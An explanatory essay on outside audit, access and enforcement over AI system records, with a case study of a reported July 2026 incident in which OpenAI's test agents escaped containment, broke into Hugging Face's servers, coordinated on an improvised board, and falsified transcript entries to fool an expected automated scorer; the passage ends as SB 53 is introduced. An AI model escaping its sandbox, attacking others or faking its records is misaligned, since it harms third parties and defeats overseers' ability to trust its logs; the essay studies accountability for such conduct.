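# How outsiders can act on the records of AI systems: audit, access and enforcement

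## What a record shows, and what an outsider needs in order to act on it

A record here means any stored trace or description of what an AI system did, or of how people built and tested it. For example, the company behind a chatbot stores its conversations, a bank's credit software writes each score to a file, and the firms that train large models test them before release and publish summaries of the results. The vendor, the company that develops or supplies the system, holds most of these records. An outsider who suspects that the system caused harm, or that the vendor broke a promise about it, therefore starts with very little evidence.

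Governments, courts and researchers have tried several ways to help outsiders act on the records of AI systems. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. Plaintiffs have sought chat logs from OpenAI and crash data from Tesla. California's SB 53 relies on reports that developers write about themselves. A good record is seldom enough. Someone also has to obtain it, check it, judge what it shows and impose a consequence, and the attempt can fail at any of these steps.

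### Four kinds of record

A log is a record that software makes automatically while the system runs: times, inputs, outputs, the version of the model, and sometimes the steps an AI agent took in other programs. Whoever runs the system tends to hold its logs. This may be the vendor or a customer, such as a bank that has licensed the vendor's model, and often each holds part of them. The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, sets a legal minimum. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing, to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 names specific contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. For other high-risk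 systems, it requires only events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, which leaves vendors considerable room to decide what to log.

Technical documentation describes the system's design, data and purpose. The vendor's staff write it and the vendor holds it. They must finish it before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's page on *Article 11*, and the AI Act requires the vendor to keep it available to national authorities for ten years. So the documentation of what a system should do may be kept more than nine years longer than the evidence of what it did. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two as records "about" a system and records "from" it.

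Test results show what happened when someone ran the system on chosen inputs and measured the outcome. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier whose maker claims that it tolerates a certain amount of noise. The tester adds that amount of noise to the test images and measures whether accuracy stays at the required level. Vendors run most tests before release and choose which results to publish. But outside researchers can test any system they can use and keep the results, so test results are the most accessible kind of record for an outsider with no legal powers.

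Self-reports are a vendor's own accounts of its system or conduct, whether it publishes them or sends them to an authority. Anyone can read the published ones. The weakness of self-reports, according to *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022), is that the company decides what becomes visible and nobody outside checks the account. The paper distinguishes disclosure, in which a company releases the document itself, from communication, in which it describes a document that stays hidden. A vendor that publishes a paragraph about a log instead of the log itself is communicating, and the reader must take the paragraph on trust.

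The European duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment of July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems in products covered by other EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems that reach the market before the December date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. For some years, then, companies will keep many logs because they find them useful, and in whatever form suits them.

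### Accountability as a relationship

Much of the writing on algorithms takes its idea of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European officials in mind, who usually have to answer to somebody because of the office they hold. Applying his definition to private companies requires one adjustment, because a company may have no such duty until a law or a contract creates it.

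A record supplies only a small part of what an outsider needs in order to act. It gives information about the conduct, and documentation may include some of the company's reasons. People and institutions have to supply the rest, including the power to make someone appear before a forum and answer follow-up questions, and a standard for deciding whether the conduct was acceptable. They also have to supply most of the explanation. A log may show that an applicant scored 41 and the pass mark was 50, but somebody at the company still has to justify the pass mark.

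Scholars disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some thought reporting and debate were enough. Bovens included consequences because he thought the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, separates real accountability from "non-committal provision of information". He set a fairly low bar, counting bad publicity and consequences imposed by a body other than the forum. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, can expose waste and suggest remedies but usually cannot enforce them, so they leave that to a parliament, which can press the minister. A company that suffers a week of hostile headlines has faced a consequence by this test, so it matters a great deal which consequence a given arrangement offers.

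### Transparency without accountability

Many disclosure rules rest on the hope that exposure alone will produce accountability. Fox (2007) questioned this hope in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, before anyone applied the idea to AI. Transparency works through shame, so people who feel no shame may not mind exposure. Fox distinguished "soft" accountability, roughly the duty to answer for one's actions, from "hard" accountability, roughly exposure to sanctions and claims for compensation, and asked which kinds of transparency lead to each.

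Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, extended this doubt to algorithms and listed ten limits of transparency as an ideal. Several apply directly to records. A practice can continue after it is disclosed if the people who know about it have no power to stop it. A company can hide an important page among many unimportant ones. People who can see the code may still not understand the system, and sometimes this includes the engineers who built it. Systems also change, so even the full code and training data would show the system only at one moment.

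Busuioc and colleagues think this criticism blames transparency for failing to do something it was never meant to do. They argue that disclosure is a necessary first step, after which a forum has to take up the information and question it. If that doesn't happen, they blame the weakness of the forum. Both sides agree that publication is not sufficient, but they differ on the remedy. A reader of Ananny and Crawford might give up on looking inside the system and instead study how it behaves among the people and institutions around it. Busuioc and colleagues reply that companies welcome that conclusion because it gives them a reason to keep the system closed and offer explanations instead of documents. On the use of records, Busuioc and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a forum with no documents can do little except accept or reject the vendor's account.

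### Five questions and a refused loan

For any attempt to use an AI record against the company that holds it, five questions help to locate where it succeeds or fails:

1. Did anyone make the record, and keep it?
2. Who can obtain it?
3. Who can check that it is true and complete?
4. Who judges it?
5. What follows from the judgment?

Judgment and consequences come directly from Bovens. The questions about making, obtaining and checking the record are meant to determine whether the forum has anything reliable to judge, which is much easier to assume with a minister's letters than with software.

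In an invented case, Marta applies to her bank for a loan of €12,000. The bank uses a scoring model that it licenses from a vendor. The model gives her a score of 41, below the pass mark of 50, and the bank refuses the loan. The log accurately records the time, the model version, every input, the score, the pass mark and the name of the employee who confirmed the refusal, and nobody has altered it since.

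The record exists, and it will still be there if Marta asks for it quickly. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendment postponed the rules for a group of high-risk uses that includes credit assessment, so the bank kept the log voluntarily. Under the coming rules, a vendor could lawfully delete its copy after six months unless another law required it to keep the copy longer. The log also leaves out what happened before she applied, including who chose 50 and what the vendor knew about the model when it sold it.

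Obtaining the log is harder. The bank has it and the vendor may have a copy, but Marta does not. The ten-year duty to keep documentation available is for the benefit of national authorities and doesn't entitle applicants to a copy. Data protection law may give her a right to some explanation, but the vendor may answer that the details are a trade secret, meaning legally protected confidential business information. Real applicants have fared worse. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm in their checks on childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When families challenged the results, Busuioc and colleagues report, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

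Suppose the bank gives her the log anyway. She can compare the recorded income with her payslips and will find the error if the bank typed in the wrong figure, because an accurate log records the figure as entered. She cannot check whether the model marks down everyone from her district, because the log covers only her own application. For that, she would need the records of many applicants, or permission to run the model herself on pairs of applications that differ only in the address. She also cannot tell whether the model used a field that the log never captured.

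Nobody disputes the log's evidence that Marta's score of 41 was below the pass mark of 50. Somebody still has to judge whether the pass mark is reasonable and whether the use of her address is lawful. That requires a standard from outside the log and a body with the authority to apply it. The bank's complaints desk will apply the bank's own policy, while a regulator or a court would apply the law if Marta can get either to take the case.

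Suppose a financial ombudsman takes Marta's case and finds that the bank treated her unfairly. Many ombudsmen can only make recommendations, in which case the bank may offer a new decision, an apology or nothing. A court could order compensation, but the model might still stay in use for the next applicant. A better log would not have helped Marta at any stage after the first.

### Levels of access

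Access means what an outsider may see or test, and it decides most of what the outsider can check. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* gives the usual definitions. With black-box access an auditor can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. White-box access opens up the model's internals: its weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Outside-the-box access covers the company around the model, including code, data, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds logs and organisational documents to this last category, and notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. Staff belong here too, since an external audit may legally require interviews, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*

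"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but writers define it differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term for a partial view of the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for an investigator's access to the logs, prompts and settings of a running system, but not to its weights or training data. The same log file therefore counts as outside-the-box material for an auditor and grey-box material for a forensic investigator. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by pairing each level of model access with an amount of company information, from minimal to comprehensive.

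In Marta's case, black-box access would let a tester submit the paired applications and measure the gap between districts. White-box access might show how the model produces the gap. Only access to the company's documents and staff could show that the vendor had seen the gap in its own tests and sold the model anyway. A court would most want that fact if the case depended on fault. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, has made it a practical question how much of this access an auditor needs.

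Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm uses an AI assistant from an outside provider. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product, and it finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match its logs against the prompts and the documents that the assistant retrieved, but it cannot look inside the model. The provider can look inside and test whether somebody poisoned the training data. The regulator arrives afterwards, sees only the harmful outputs, and has to infer the cause by experimenting on a substitute model. Its conclusion is the least certain of the three, although it is the one with the power to punish. The provider has the best evidence but may itself be at fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these positions as idealised, and a regulator with strong legal powers can do better. Still,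 *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly concludes that no single actor sees everything in ordinary practice. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, and outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

### Audits, regulators and courts

An audit is a systematic check of a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard. It is independent if the company does not control the auditor. Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies seldom share the results. Diakopoulos argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* (November 2026) that even independent audits produce information but do not guarantee accountability, because some forum still has to understand the findings and use them. Facebook's civil rights audit is an example. As the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing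 and Accountability* recounts, the company commissioned the audit in 2018, and in July 2020 the auditors published 89 pages that found "significant setbacks for civil rights" in its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, replied that Facebook would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. Nothing obliged it to adopt the rest. Audits do have some leverage, according to Diakopoulos, because a sounder method leaves a company less room to dispute what the findings mean.

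Regulator access is a public authority's legal power to demand records from a company or inspect it without its consent. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, can request information and carry out remote and on-site inspections, and the 2026 amendment clarified both powers. According to Orrick, the office now exclusively supervises systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It also receives reports of serious incidents from those providers. Such a regulator can obtain, check and judge a record itself, but an injured person cannot make it act and may never see what it finds. Writing about the draft AI Act, Busuioc and colleagues warned that confidentiality rules could let a few officials see the evidence while keeping it from the public.

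Legal recourse lets the person harmed decide whether to act, by complaining or suing. The usual first step is a preservation demand, a formal notice telling the company to keep records that may matter later. A subpoena is an enforceable order to hand over records or testify, and discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can make the other produce relevant evidence. Courts can award damages, which most auditors cannot, but they also expect more of a record. Dehghantanha and Homayoun stress that evidence must survive an opponent's challenge, so the party presenting it needs to show who has held it and that nobody has changed it. This is difficult with AI systems, which rarely save the text in the model's context when it answered or the activations behind the answer. Providers also update models without notice, so a plaintiff who repeats the same question a month later may be testing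 a different system. There is also no standard procedure for getting evidence from a provider.

### What record-keeping does to the conduct it records

Chappidi and colleagues argue that a duty to keep records also changes the conduct being recorded. The five questions leave out this effect because they treat the record as a fixed thing that outsiders can or cannot reach. The argument builds on Philip Agre, who observed in the 1990s that before a computer can track an activity, people have to break it into units the computer can store, and that they then begin to adapt their work to those units. Anything the units don't capture goes unrecorded. In one of the paper's examples, employers measure office attendance by counting badge swipes, and some employees swipe and leave. Amazon responded by redefining a visit as at least two hours. At Marta's bank, the log field for the employee who confirmed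 the refusal has the same weakness. It ensures that somebody clicks, but the log doesn't record whether that person read the application, so an overseer who works from the log will count every refusal as reviewed by a human.

They surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Most organisations (87%) kept automatic records, mainly for internal reasons: 74% kept them to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 31% to comply with laws and regulations. Only 11% had received a query or challenge about their records from outside. When record-keeping began, 22% said, employees behaved differently, often for the better, taking more care over documentation. Twenty-three respondents, possibly including some of the same people, said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

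The sample came from an online recruitment platform, most respondents had five years' experience or less, and they were describing their own workplaces, so the percentages are a rough guide at best and may not apply to the companies that train the largest models. The survey better supports the claim that people adapt to records than the broader claim that records determine what overseers notice. That broader claim rests mainly on Agre's theory. In a free-text answer, one respondent described colleagues who made mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit, so an auditor who compared the records with the targets during the audit would have found nothing wrong.

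## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. Hundreds of copies of the models, running as agents, escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended the attack and learned a week after it ended that its own agents were responsible.

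Hugging Face had logs of what an intruder had done on its servers. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), but nobody there had connected them with a break-in at another company. The state attorneys general and members of Congress who later suspected OpenAI of negligence had neither the logs nor the transcripts, and started from press reports and what the two companies published.

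### How the two sets of records came together

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced, based on its own logs, that an outside party had entered its production systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Representative Casar. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

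According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in to its own systems. Its investigators had also found the same third-party account and the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

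The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and concerned something else the agents were doing. OpenAI might have discovered the attack from the stolen credentials. But if Hugging Face had kept poor logs or stayed quiet, only OpenAI would have known, and it alone would have decided whether to tell anyone.

According to OpenAI's report, agents used publicly exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert, on 5 July, revealed that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed its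 cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI staff first described the May events publicly in early August, at the Black Hat security conference.

### What each account added

Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem on 29 July. It reported more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. Such an account can show what an intruder did and took, but little about why.

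OpenAI followed with a 37-page report on 26 August, which added details of the early warnings and the company's response. OpenAI estimated that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. It also conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", an admission critics soon used against the company.

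On the same day, outsiders from METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) and Redwood Research (which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave) published a 91-page report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

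The transcripts also corrected the public account of the agents' motive, which only someone with access to their chains of thought could have established. Press reports had led the attorneys general to write that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, but the transcripts showed that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Most of them were mainly interested in Hugging Face for information about ExploitGym's automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had got those answers.

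The reviewers did not see OpenAI's August report before it came out, and their agreement with the company did not cover checking its claims. Their own August report therefore does not independently confirm OpenAI's, and OpenAI's account of the June and July alerts, and of what its staff did about them, rests largely on the company's word.

Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compared the documents and listed what OpenAI had left out. OpenAI's report does not include the prompt its researchers gave the agents, any code snippets, or the more alarming messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. It does quote a short note from May in which an agent asked others for a missing file, and it gives a hypothetical example of a message. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt.

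The prompt matters because it would show what limits OpenAI had set. The outside reviewers saw the instructions and report that each agent was told to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Readers have to accept that paraphrase, because the public has no other access to this central evidence. Busuioc and colleagues would call this communication about a record rather than disclosure of it.

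### The terms of the outside review

On 28 July METR published an outline of how independent investigators could look into an AI system's behaviour after an incident, including how training had produced the behaviour. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR. They spent two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then invited them back twice in response to gaps they had pointed out, for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which they valued at about $400,000.

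OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and eventually about 1,300 transcripts with the chains of thought intact. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The three outsiders could not query the main model, an unreleased research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. The outsiders had the company's records but no model to question, the reverse of what outsiders usually get. They could read what the model had done, but could not rerun it with a different prompt to see whether it would do the same again.

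The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs.

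The agreement also dropped three topics from METR's outline, so the reviewers could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. An engineer would call the last of these the root cause. METR had called for independent investigations of root causes, but the first case after that call largely went without one. The review explains the incident mainly through the agents' actions and the reasons they wrote down.

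OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, a claim the reviewers had no mandate to check. It chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so some critics describe the review as covering a single week.

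OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages from the chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The reviewers paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. They also stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still can't see what was removed, but this statement is useful because it comes from the reviewers rather than the company.

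OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone over several rounds of drafts, and the reviewers made changes in response. In a footnote, the reviewers say they were aware that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their claims. Refusing a fee therefore removes only part of a reviewer's dependence on the company. METR still needs developers to let it in next time, and developers can decline until laws such as Illinois's SB 315 make audits compulsory.

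### How the reviewers tested for missing records

Outsiders cannot tell from reading the transcripts a company gives them whether it has held others back. The reviewers therefore compared two records of the same activity. The message board stored every message an agent posted, and the agent's transcript should contain the action that posted it. The reviewers drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that posted each one. If many messages had no matching transcript, transcripts were missing.

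On the second visit, the method showed that the transcripts were incomplete. By then OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Fifteen messages in the sample concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three to an author. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

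Before that visit, the reviewers had proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI had preferred to go ahead with the data they had and describe the gaps in the report, because collecting the rest would take much longer. After the test, OpenAI collected a fuller set and invited the reviewers back. This time the transcripts came from a simple search for any ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. The reviewers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them and six more to a likely author, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the reviewers could read only a little over 90% of the activity.

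Because of sampling error, one miss in 100 is also compatible with a true figure nearer 95%, but that would hardly change the conclusion. A larger limitation is that both records came from OpenAI. Someone could have hidden an agent by removing both its transcript and its messages from the board. That would have been harder than withholding a file, and the reviewers saw no sign of it. They had more reason to worry that the agents themselves had deleted messages, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights. The reviewers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. The test also did not cover anything outside those dates, and it could detect little of what agents had shared by other routes.

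### Records that the agents had falsified

Even a complete set of transcripts would have been partly inaccurate, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set. These entries show one command where the computer had run another. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

The falsified entries the reviewers found were small, obvious experiments. The reviewers looked for subtler or larger ones and found none, but noted that a good enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. Their first search for deception had missed this kind of tampering, and they confirmed it only on the third visit, with the fuller set of data.

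The agents' reasoning shows that they prepared false evidence because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answer in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts. Chappidi and colleagues describe office workers who adapt their conduct to whatever their employer records, and the agents similarly adapted their transcripts to the check they expected. The reviewers found very little reasoning about hiding from people, though they caution that their searches could have missed it.

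The transcripts were far too long for the three reviewers to read, with many running to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the incident. It produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the reviewers sometimes took a while to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not spell out that an agent had acted deceptively by submitting malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues say they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They also say that a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time without AI help, which seems right. The next investigation will probably need AI help too, and using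 a different developer's model would at least avoid the most awkward problem, which is having a model analyse an incident it took part in.

### Was the review good enough?

The reviewers thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period, noted that the company had handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for investigations of this kind. OpenAI had no obligation to invite them, and it let them publish findings that made the incident look worse.

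Members of Congress were much less satisfied with the review. In a letter of 2 September, Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the logs. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what came after it (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

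Casar is right that the investigators did not have all the models' output, but they had most of the relevant activity for the week of the attack, and they had evidence for saying so. The narrow scope is harder to defend, because OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could examine, and careful work on the transcripts could not make up for that.

In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. An agent's own label is weak evidence of its origin, but the researchers also suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access to it. If so, the company knew of a related episode when it agreed to a review that excluded the question of a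 wider pattern. The researchers could find the posts without anyone's permission because the website was public.

### The attorneys general's demand to keep records

By the time the August reports appeared, a legal effort was already under way. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to demand that the company preserve its records. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) led the group. The letter lists eleven categories of material:

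- the intrusion itself;
- how OpenAI discovered it;
- the unreleased model;
- internal reviews and public statements;
- cases in which models used exposed credentials;
- tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks;
- earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models;
- notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves;
- safety policies for model testing;
- complaints and recommendations about safeguards;
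- the staff involved in any of this.

Under American law, a company must generally keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and a preservation demand like this one makes it hard to claim that a lawsuit was unexpected. If the company destroys the evidence anyway, a court can punish it for spoliation, for example by telling the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable, but only if somebody sues. The demand does not entitle the sender to see any of the records.

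Such a demand also protects only what still exists when it arrives. OpenAI's engineers had begun cleaning up two weeks earlier, reinstalling the software on compromised machines, removing accounts that agents had created and starting to rebuild whole systems. This was sensible security work, and OpenAI says it preserved some material, including the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July and files the agents had left with the third company. Anyone who later wants to examine the original machines will have to rely on whatever copies OpenAI chose to make before the letter came.

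The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report wrongdoing, and to stop running tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could run them safely. OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. The letter cannot force OpenAI to stop the other tests, since only a court could order that.

### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further on 20 August by issuing a subpoena under its consumer protection law. The subpoena, the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026), makes 16 requests for documents or written answers and gives OpenAI until 14 September to respond. A separate subpoena from 42 states concerns ChatGPT.

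This instrument is much stronger on paper. It orders OpenAI to hand over every document relating to the intrusion and the tests that led to it, which seems to include the transcripts and the prompt. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when and why. OpenAI must also list anything it withholds as legally privileged, in enough detail for the state to assess the claim, and must keep the originals. Whoever compiles the answer must swear in an affidavit that nothing has been concealed or altered.

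The requests also cover the areas that OpenAI had kept out of the METR and Redwood review: every other incident in which an OpenAI model entered a system without permission, the safety measures around the tests, and any concerns about missing policies or oversight. An outsider would need these records to judge whether the company had been careless.

Legal privilege may be the hardest obstacle. OpenAI's report says that outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting the company's lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way and then argue that the findings are confidential legal work. American courts have sometimes rejected this argument, particularly when the company would have needed the same investigation for ordinary business reasons.

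The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* points out other weaknesses in the subpoena. None of its 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers or conduct aimed at the state, which gives OpenAI an obvious ground for contesting the scope. The subpoena also states no penalty for refusal. If OpenAI refused, the state would normally have to ask a court to order it to comply, and OpenAI could argue there that the requests are too broad.

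The law Alabama is relying on also fits the incident awkwardly. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) says the investigation will find out whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, but that law is about misleading consumers, and this was an attack on another company during an internal test. Alabama's case would be much stronger if the records showed that OpenAI had told its customers one thing about safety while its staff were reporting another. The state cannot know whether they do until it gets them, which is perhaps why it asked for so many.

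One request asks for the name of every employee who has ever raised a concern about the safety of any model test. The Next Web thinks this complements the earlier letter's demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. It may, since a state that knows who complained can notice if that person is later dismissed. But the request also requires the company to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may have spoken up on the understanding that their names would be kept confidential.

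Before its report came out, OpenAI said publicly that it was conducting a thorough review and would send a technical report to the relevant authorities. A technical report does not satisfy a demand for the documents it is based on.

### The questions from Congress

In a letter to OpenAI dated 31 July, members of Congress from both parties raised questions about how the company secured and monitored its tests, and asked for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Casar sent OpenAI a longer list of questions on 10 August and asked for the logs.

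A company can ignore a letter from an individual member of Congress without legal penalty. A committee has more power, because it can call hearings and, under its own rules, issue subpoenas. Knowingly giving false answers to a formal congressional investigation can also be a crime. In practice, most inquiries start with a letter and rely on the company's wish to avoid a hearing or subpoena.

OpenAI answered Casar on 31 August. By his account, the reply referred him to the company's Black Hat presentation, its blog post, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of the server software that the agents had exploited. It did not include the logs. Casar replied two days later that this was "insufficient". He still wanted to know how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, and whether monitoring systems had been disconnected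 during earlier tests, as the press had reported. He also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety framework before testing them, and whether it had told any government agency about the incident, which California's SB 53 may have required.

OpenAI offered the METR and Redwood report as part of its reply to a lawmaker, although several of his questions concerned matters that the reviewers had no permission to examine. The reviewers had been clear about those limits. Even so, a narrow review by respected outsiders can benefit the company that commissions it, because it can easily leave the impression that they have looked into everything.

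OpenAI let its evaluations continue after the alert of 27 June, but after the alert of 5 July it took the affected server offline and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Casar therefore overstates when he writes that the company let its evaluations continue after both early alerts. His criticism still holds, because the attack began almost immediately after the tests resumed.

Hawley opened a formal investigation on 9 September as chairman of a Senate subcommittee. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he asked 16 questions, requested a wide range of internal documents by 1 October, and complained that OpenAI's report had left out important details. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI took no stronger action once staff knew that agents were misbehaving. The evidence for that charge comes from OpenAI itself, as The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating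 OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* observes. Critics have drawn their best material from the company's report and are now asking for the records behind it. OpenAI's spokesperson told Kapko that the company had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

Blumenthal's letter, sent the same day, set a deadline of 24 September. He asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and to say when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. He also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, and whether they had received unrestricted access to the logs for the whole operation. The published terms of the review already show that they had not received unrestricted access. Blumenthal used the episode to argue for his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make independent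 audits mandatory.

All these deadlines have passed. OpenAI does not have to publish what it sends to Alabama or to a senator, so unless one of the parties announces the outcome or the dispute reaches a court, the public may not learn whether OpenAI answered fully or refused.

Blumenthal also asked about records that may never exist. On 3 September, eight days after the two reports, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Blumenthal cites safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face review, who warned that changes to how the model reasons could make a similar investigation harder. The reviewers in August could establish why the agents had attacked Hugging Face because the agents had reasoned in text that people could read. If a future model does more of its reasoning without leaving readable text, a subpoena for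 its chain of thought will produce much less.

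## California's SB 53: a law that relies on developers' own reports

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law of its kind. It requires the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI, to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check the plan or the reports.

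### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers have most of the duties, and the state can fine only them under the act.

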